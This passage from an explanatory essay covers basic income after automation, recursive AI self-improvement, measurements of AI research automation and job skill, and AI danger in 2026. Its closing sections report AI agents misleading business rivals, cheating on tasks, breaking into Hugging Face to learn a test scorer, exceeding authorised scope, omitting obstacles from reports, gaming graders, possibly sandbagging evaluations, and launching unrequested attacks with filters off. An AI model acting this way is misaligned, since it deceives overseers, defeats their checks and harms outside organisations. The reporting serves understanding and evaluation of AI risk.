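Oil states are a mild test of whether payments would last, however, because oil removes only the need for taxes, and their rulers still need soldiers and officials and have to fear revolt. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that suggests how much this fear matters. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s.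 In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival. The Sultan of Oman came to power during an armed rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over. If that explains his schools and clinics, a ruler with an unbeatable army of machines would have less reason to provide them.

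Norway and Alaska are the hopeful cases. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. It put much of the income into a public fund and kept taxing its citizens heavily. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large unearned income well, but its government still depends on its citizens' work, taxes and military service.

Alaska comes closer to a basic income. Its voters set up a fund for part of the state's oil revenue in 1976, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor cut the payment from about 2,050 dollars to 1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the legislature must approve dividends each year, like any other spending. The 2025 dividend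 was 1,000 dollars, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

Alaska's popular dividend lost most of its value even though almost every voter received it. Alaskans had wages, and they also wanted schools, roads and low taxes. Voters with no other income would surely defend a payment harder, but Alaska's case shows that one can shrink for decades without anyone abolishing it.

### Pensioners and their working children

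People who expect the payments to last can point to pensioners, as Trammell and Ho do, and to the long growth of social spending. Before the First World War, hardly any government spent as much as 2% of national output on pensions, health and poor relief. OECD countries now spend about a fifth on average. The share rose as countries got richer, and full automation would make them much richer.

But workers also gained a great deal of power over the same century. They won the vote, formed unions and fought in two world wars, and their taxes paid for the new benefits. The growth of social spending could mean that rich societies are generous, but it fits equally well with the view that governments pay people they need. No country has yet grown rich while needing nobody's work, so the record is not enough to decide between these explanations.

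Pensioners have more than votes to protect them. If the state stopped paying them, their working children would have to support them, so those children oppose cuts too. Workers also expect to grow old, and many people think of a pension as something its owner has earned by paying in for forty years. Children too young to vote rely on parents who can and on a state that will need their work later.

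American benefits give some idea of what a record of work is worth. In early 2025 the average retired worker received nearly 2,000 dollars a month from Social Security, which people qualify for by working and paying contributions. Supplemental Security Income, a federal programme for old and disabled people with little money and often little record of work, paid a single person at most 967 dollars a month in federal money. Adults in both groups can vote. Supplemental Security Income is meant only as a minimum, so the gap does not reflect leverage alone, but it is consistent with the suspicion that people without a claim from past work do worse.

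After full automation, nobody would have working relatives, and before long nobody would have a record of contributions. But recipients' votes would count for more. Today's claimants are a minority who need the consent of taxpaying workers. In an automated economy, nearly every voter would live on the payments and a small number of owners would pay the taxes, so a party that promised to cut the payments could hardly win an honest election. Pensions are therefore a good precedent as long as voters control the state, but they are not evidence that voters would keep that control.

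### Fixing rights in advance

People have the most leverage while employers, treasuries and armies still need them, so Laine urges societies to secure the goodwill of states before that need disappears. Societies could write a right to an income into the constitution, or give every citizen shares long before wages collapse. A payment that rises automatically with total output would also avoid the situation in Alaska, where the legislature has to settle the amount every year.

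An early start would also help because people defend what they already have. A government that had paid a dividend for thirty years would face anger if it stopped, and large owners might hesitate to support ending it. The same courts protect small and large shareholdings, so a billionaire who lets the state take a pensioner's shares has reason to fear losing his own. This gives powerful people a selfish reason to respect everyone's property, provided there are many of them and none is strong enough to do without the law.

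Governments have nevertheless taken property from one group while protecting everyone else's. When the United States interned most of its citizens of Japanese descent on the West Coast in 1942, many of them lost farms and businesses, and the Supreme Court upheld their removal. They had constitutional rights in a working democracy. Congress apologised and paid compensation in 1988, when Japanese Americans had votes, allies and seats in Congress.

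A constitutional right to an income would need someone able to enforce it against the government. Judges can order a payment, but an official or a machine has to make it. If the finance ministry, the banks and the police all ran on systems controlled by one office, whoever held that office could ignore the judges. The guarantee would be stronger if different institutions controlled those systems, and if the machines that made the payments obeyed the courts when they disagreed with the president. Legislators would have to put these arrangements in place while a president who opposed them still needed people to carry out his orders.

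## Whether AI would stay at the level of human workers

Constitutional rights, shareholdings and reserved posts would have to protect people for decades, and AI could change a great deal in that time. The basic income scenario also requires that AI does not soon move far beyond human workers. This is open to doubt because AI research is itself a job, so full automation includes building better AI.

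An AI researcher thinks of a change to a model, writes code to test it, runs the test on many chips, checks the results for mistakes and decides whether to include the change in the next model. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could do such work better than people. It would design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

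Even without an intelligence explosion, AI would be unlikely to reach human level in every job at the same time. MIRI points out that Go programs took about a year to progress from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. It expects weak AI to have a mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong AI to fall well outside the human range. AI would become good enough for the easiest jobs long before the hardest, and would probably keep improving at the easy ones, so by the time it could do every job, it would be far ahead of people in many of them.

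If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI can far outperform trained people with good tools at only a few real tasks, its results might level off near human results even as the systems kept improving. But AI research does not seem to be close to such a limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

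### Research that speeds up research

A better model speeds up later research. But researchers make the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose a company with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips needs 12 months to develop a new generation of its model. Each generation doubles the speed of research, but takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The second generation then takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third 6.75, and the company finishes ten generations in under four years. If each generation speeds up research by only 20%, the second takes 12 × 1.5/1.2 = 15 months and the third almost 19, and ten generations take 33 years. AI may do all the research in both cases, but only the first resembles the intelligence explosion Good described.

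Even in the fast case, the pace would eventually stop increasing. If a training run takes at least three months however clever the researcher is, the company reaches that limit at the sixth generation and produces four generations a year from then on. At that pace, AI would still spend little time merely matching people.

Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, turn this into a condition that companies could test. They distinguish AI that can replace human researchers at the same cost from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even though staff and chips do not grow. Good assumed that the first would bring the second. In their model it does so only if

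r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less computation to reach a given level of ability. The other two factors, e and c, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of AI ability. One more point on this index raises research effort by a proportion e, and c converts a gain in efficiency back into points.

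They estimate that r is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put c at about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points of capability. The condition then holds if e exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close companies are to a self-sustaining loop by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) with Claude Opus 4.8, two Anthropic models 16 points apart. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold, so the loop does not yet appear to sustain itself.

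This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' work is only one part of research. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each point added 19%, well above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold and all of it came with the last eight points, each added 9%, the same as the original estimate. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

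Progress need not be slow even if the loop is below the threshold. Companies keep adding chips and staff, and those alone could push AI past the human level.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

Anthropic measures research automation on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. None of the work had reached AL5.

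Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work, so ratings of Claude that were too high would inflate the result. The index measures how much of the work AI leads, but not whether that work includes the decisions that progress depends on.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays from agents for every human workday. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company wants an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

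OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but at only 25% of those to write code for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the gain.

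OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas came from. Those who worked on the first and longest stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said they came up with the main idea themselves, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One interviewee had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in ideas for much longer.

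None of this shows how much faster the models themselves improve. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a review based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

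The two findings are compatible because Anthropic compared its pace with that of an imaginary company without AI, while METR compared it with the real company of 2025, which had fewer people and chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year, so a doubled pace need not come from AI doing research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI contributes. By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further. Anthropic removed a good deal from the published review, including what exactly drives the speed-up, so outsiders cannot check the cause.

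Academic experiments are easier to check but much smaller. In one from November 2026, an AI model rewrote some of the numbers that store what it has learned, and its score on mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started again from the original model, so no gain built on an earlier one (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Good's argument requires gains that accumulate. Wen surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that some systems can improve how they produce later improvements in limited settings, but found no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

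### People, chips and other limits

At present, human attention holds the process back. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people's instructions, feedback or approval. In a 100-minute session, an agent that worked twice as fast would save only ten minutes, while one that never had to wait would save 80. A bottleneck like this can therefore keep progress steady for years and then disappear suddenly.

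A large jump in AI ability may not require full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research while people still do some of it.

Anthropic's hiring suggests that people still contribute something the company cannot get from its own model. Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, yet the company's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to a stock-market filing cited in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But the share of beginners among new technical staff has fallen from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

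If agents replaced the remaining researchers, they would still have to share the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. A million new researchers would mostly wait in line for the same machines. Better ideas may also need larger computers before they pay off. An extreme version of this is

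capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power used in training, and min means the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers would then have to wait for somebody to build more data centres.

Building larger computers takes electricity, money and permission. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Investors will also stop paying for larger computers if the rest of the economy grows too slowly to justify the cost.

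Any of these limits could stop progress, but few would stop it at the level of human workers. A shortage of electricity might leave AI unable to do many jobs, so that people keep working, or it might stop progress only after AI had far surpassed people. Data is the best candidate for a limit near the human level. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but it needs outside examples to learn what makes a good teacher or diplomat. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI greatly surpasses people at improving algorithms and similar tasks but not at other practical work. Even then, AI would surpass people at several of the skills that worry the critics, because software and mathematics include those skills. The narrow phase could also end abruptly if a system discovered how to learn other skills from much less data.

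### Which jobs would go first

Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to be fastest where results are easy to verify, as in software, mathematics and games. AI research is largely software work, which an agent can do without a body. For AI to do care work, construction and repair, it would need robots that can cope with an unfamiliar bathroom or a rusted pipe, and the results of such work are often harder to verify. AI may therefore take over AI research well before it can do every other job.

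Employers then have to adopt it, and not all of them do so as quickly as an AI company. Ramp, which supplies payment cards to American businesses, can see what its customers buy. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article for German investors, 44.8% of Ramp's customers were paying Anthropic by November 2026. But 1% of companies accounted for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned, so most customers were buying very little. Ramp also serves many technology firms, so adoption is probably lower in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

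Suppose AI can take over AI research in 2030 and produces a superintelligence in 2035. If other employers hand over 4% of today's jobs to AI each year from 2030, people will still hold 80% of them when the superintelligence arrives, and few countries will have a reason to pay everyone an income that replaces wages. The last job would go in 2055, so AI would have to stay near the human level for 25 years before the basic income scenario could begin. These dates and rates are made up, but the scenario always requires AI to stay near the human level for longer than employers take to adopt it.

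A superintelligence might speed up adoption, for instance by designing cheap robots, and people might well receive a generous income afterwards. But it would be very different from the machines in the scenario. It would not necessarily be hostile, but the banks, police and auditors that might hold back AI of roughly human ability would offer little protection against it. People's safety would depend almost entirely on whether it sought power and whom it obeyed.

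The transition would also leave less time to find mistakes. In its *Technical primer*, the British government's AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace the testing of safeguards. It adds that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next. A flaw that developers missed in one model could then affect the design of its successors.

### Stopping at the human level on purpose

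Even if no technical limit keeps AI at the level of human workers, governments and companies might agree to hold it there. Several people who would have to take part have asked for steps in this direction. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Amodei asked for government regulation and a broader slowdown the same month. But Ghaffary reports that President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

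A company that paused alone would mostly let a rival take the lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes Anthropic's alternative, a pause that several leading developers in several countries would join and could verify. Verifying it would require tracking chips as well as models, because developers can move computing power from one model to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to such models in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI found that its researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving computing power to other models.

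An agreement to hold AI at the level of human workers would also be hard to time. If it takes effect when AI matches human AI researchers, people may still have to nurse patients and repair roofs because robots can't yet do so. Waiting until AI can do every job may give automated researchers years to develop AI beyond the human level. To reach full automation without going far past it, governments would have to let robots and limited services improve while forbidding better general systems. In practice, this would permanently bar AI from one job, designing more capable AI.

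They would also have to limit the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. After three more years at that rate, a country could run about 97 times as many copies of its models, so people would face far more agents even if none became better than a human worker.

An agreement that does all this is conceivable, and the effort would be modest compared with the size of an automated economy. But it would have to last indefinitely, because each new government would again be tempted to build something better. A peaceful plateau at the level of human workers is therefore politically possible, but nobody should expect it to follow from full automation alone.

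### Signs of acceleration or a plateau

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that companies track, among other things, how much of their research spending goes to capital rather than staff, and whether human oversight keeps up. Together with the condition from Cunningham and colleagues, these measures would help show how AI is likely to develop.

| What to observe | Expected if the loop sustains itself | Expected if progress levels off |
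|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per point of capability | Above about 15% | Below about 15%, and no longer rising |
| Pace at a company whose staff and chips do not grow | Speeds up | Slows down |
| Central ideas behind new models | Come increasingly from AI | Still come from people |
| Repeated rounds of self-improvement | Gains accumulate | Later rounds add little |
| Human researchers | Companies can do without them | Companies keep hiring them |

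The table omits Anthropic's 26% because a rise to 90% would fit both columns. People might soon no longer be needed in the process, or the last 10% might delay everything else. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not settle the dispute in advance, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how research works.

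An experiment would help more than another count of agents. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how extra capability affects research. A company could give some teams its newest model and others last year's, give every team the same number of chips, and compare their progress. It would first have to persuade the second group to accept the older model. When OpenAI polled 28 of its researchers, according to Infobae, 27 preferred its newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

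## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about job skill and danger

If being better at jobs makes AI more dangerous, the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 should have become more dangerous as their work improved. They could have become more able to do harm, more inclined to do it, or both. Companies and outside testers have published figures on job performance, dangerous abilities and conduct, but seldom for the same model under the same conditions.

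### Office tasks and freelance projects

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of AI on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as making a spreadsheet or a set of slides from reference files, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Other professionals from the same field then compared the AI's work with the task writer's, without knowing which was which. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports that OpenAI collected 30 reviewed tasks per occupation and publicly released five per occupation, 220 in all. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that on those 220 tasks, graders judged the work of the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert's 47.6% of the time.

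That score is a little further from equality than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour. Two equally good people who tied in 20% of comparisons and each won half of the rest would each score 60%.

OpenAI now uses an internal second version of the test, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On another test, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, the new model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. A model with an independent 91% chance of being right on each attempt would get about the same score. Many employers would tolerate that error rate, about one in eleven, in a trainee whose work was checked, but few would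 tolerate it in one whose work wasn't.

The Remote Labor Index, built by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests whether AI agents can finish whole freelance projects. It contains 240 real assignments in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, which took professionals over 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth 144,000 dollars in total. The median project takes a person about 11.5 hours and costs 200 dollars, according to Scale AI. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they find that work at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

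Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, or from six projects to about 39. A client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed still has to check all of them, so an automation rate of 16% doesn't yet save 16% of the labour.

Both tests leave out much of what employees do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect high scores to go with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could take over an entire occupation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI came closer to testing whether it could by giving six models pieces of Epoch's own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them lead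 its index of AI ability.

### A working week at even odds

METR measures how long a task AI can handle. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software and research, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon at 50% success is h, the value of t at which p is one half.

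METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In November METR published a new version with much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold each year.

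A model with a horizon of one working week fails half the time on tasks of that length. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 10 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. An employer filling a pharmacist's post would care more about the 99% horizon than about the 50% horizon reported in headlines.

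The long end of the scale is also uncertain. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of five to 66 hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the sample of human testers was very small and drawn largely from METR's own circle. He adds, as METR acknowledges, that the tasks rarely penalize mistakes, seldom limit resources and never involve working with or against anyone else. A computer can score the results of every task, but METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

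The November version, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

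Records from inside AI companies suggest even shorter horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible assignments. Forecasts that extend METR's trend give horizons more than 30 times longer. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the code may finish in a tenth of the time that METR's testers need, so the same work counts as a much shorter task. But the gap is too wide to treat a horizon of "a working week" as the ability to replace an employee for a week.

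### Unemployment in November 2026

Total employment in the United States shows little sign that AI is replacing workers. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reported that the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can fall because people give up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and 178,000 people left the workforce. But if all 178,000 had stayed and found nothing, the rate would have been about 4.1%. The number of people who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them fell by 120,000. The newspaper gives retirement and Donald Trump's restrictions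 on immigration as reasons fewer people are competing for work.

AI has probably created some jobs too, since factories and construction firms are hiring for the investment boom. Samuel Tombs, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, expects higher interest rates and employers' growing use of AI to slow hiring in early 2027. The national rate could also hide large job losses in a few occupations, but it rules out anything close to full automation. No government yet has to pay most of its citizens an income in place of wages.

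### A Critical rating before full automation

In September 2026, while people still held nearly all these jobs, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

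GPT-6.2 Astra is at the same level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi's newsletter review of OpenAI's safety documents, quotes the company as also rating the model High for biological and chemical risk and, for the first time in a released model, High for AI self-improvement. Paying customers can use the model, but only a small, separately approved group gets the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

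Security engineering is one of the eight jobs in this argument whose skills could do great harm in the wrong hands. AI can apparently already do the dangerous part of that job, though it still fails at most freelance design projects. So the ability to do every job may be sufficient for danger but not necessary. AI that could do every job would have these skills, but a model needs only a few skills to threaten a hospital network or a power company.

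Many of the people who are most afraid expect danger before AI can do every job. Their fear rests mostly on AI's ability to do one job, AI research. After METR reported in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such short forecasts as outliers even among people who fear an AI takeover.

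Commercial demand may speed up the development of dangerous skills. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built a test of 206 tasks from the 11 fields in which they expect the most expensive models to be worth their price. They criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, and they left out government and real estate. Their fields include cybersecurity, biology and the improvement of AI by AI, which closely match the three areas of danger that OpenAI tracks. If they are right about which fields will justify the price of these models, companies have the strongest reason to improve their models in the fields where misuse would do the most damage.

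Other evidence suggests that AI improves at most kinds of work together. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found mostly a "rising tide", in which AI gets gradually better at nearly everything, rather than "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks. If harmful skills improve in the same way, there would be no long period in which AI was good at work and poor at harm. But the study covers only tasks that a language model can do in text, and the large gains in fields where a computer can check the answer may follow a different pattern.

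Dangerous abilities don't all improve together either. On high-level biological questions, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. One outside group found large improvements, a second found gains and losses, and two leading experts judged the model weak at devising threats. Zvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. If so, the scores understate its abilities by an unknown amount.

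The Critical rating supports the first step of the argument from jobs to danger, that some jobs require capacities that could do great harm. It doesn't establish the third step, that these capacities are enough to take control from humanity. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. A long period in which people lived safely with such models would also count against the critics, because it would show great ability under human control, but a few months are too short to show this.

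### Misconduct at work

In 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran several competing models in Vending-Bench, a test in which each model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 misled its rivals, for instance by sending them to expensive suppliers while keeping its cheap ones secret. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and Andon Labs concluded that the model had taken those instructions literally.

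METR ran into a related problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated by getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the rest. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if METR leaves those attempts out. Misconduct can therefore raise a model's score on a job test and make the model appear more skilled.

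The most serious case came in July, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR published reports on it in August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. This finding does not establish what the model was trying to achieve.

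These models pursued a bank balance, a score or an assigned task by means that nobody had approved. None of them tried to gain lasting power over people. Their behavior resembles that of the factory system that alters the land registry more than a plot against humanity. The Hugging Face agents do fit one part of the theory of instrumental goals, because they sought information as a means to something else. They also showed that hundreds of copies can act together without being told to. But they all had the same assignment, so we can't tell from this case whether copies working for opposing employers would also cooperate.

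Conduct has not clearly improved since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Such an omission could leave a manager expecting a factory to open in June without knowing that a transformer is missing. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi adds that the model often does more than users asked and is very good at producing what an automatic grader would rate highly. He describes users' reactions as mostly negative, though these are impressions from people who chose to comment. Sam Altman also conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make the new models pleasant to work with.

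### Safeguards off and tests gone wrong

Some of the most alarming figures come from models tested without their normal safeguards. In September, The Next Web reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity filters and put an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

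Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests the company had set up incorrectly. The tests involved attacking computers, so the breaches are at least as much evidence of the company's mistake as of the models' aims, though the organisations were still broken into.

Whether to test an AI system with its safeguards on depends on what the tester wants to know. Customers want to know what the product will do with its filters on, but a test of whether skilled AI tends to exceed its instructions has to turn them off, because a filter can hide a bad tendency without removing it. If a model attempted something forbidden in 29% of tempting situations and a filter stopped 99% of the attempts, the product would do harm in only about 0.3% of those situations, but it would still rely entirely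 on the filter.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a contrary result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, also tested both on ordinary work. The first four rows of the table give its results, and the other rows come from OpenAI and the AI Security Institute. A model that leads another by 45 Elo points is expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons between them.

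| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench v4.0) | 40% | 59% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench-AA) | 60% | 69% |
| Reasoning over professional documents, every criterion met (GDP.pdf) | 27% | 31% |
| Professional tasks adapted from GDPval (GDPval-AA v2) | About 45 Elo points ahead | Behind |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity level | Below Critical | Critical |
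| Oversteps its permitted target in OpenAI's test | 48% | 0% |
| Completes an attack nobody asked for in the institute's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The newer model was better at most of the work and more dangerous in cybersecurity, as the critics would expect. But it was worse at the tasks adapted from GDPval, so job skill isn't a single quantity that rises or falls with danger.

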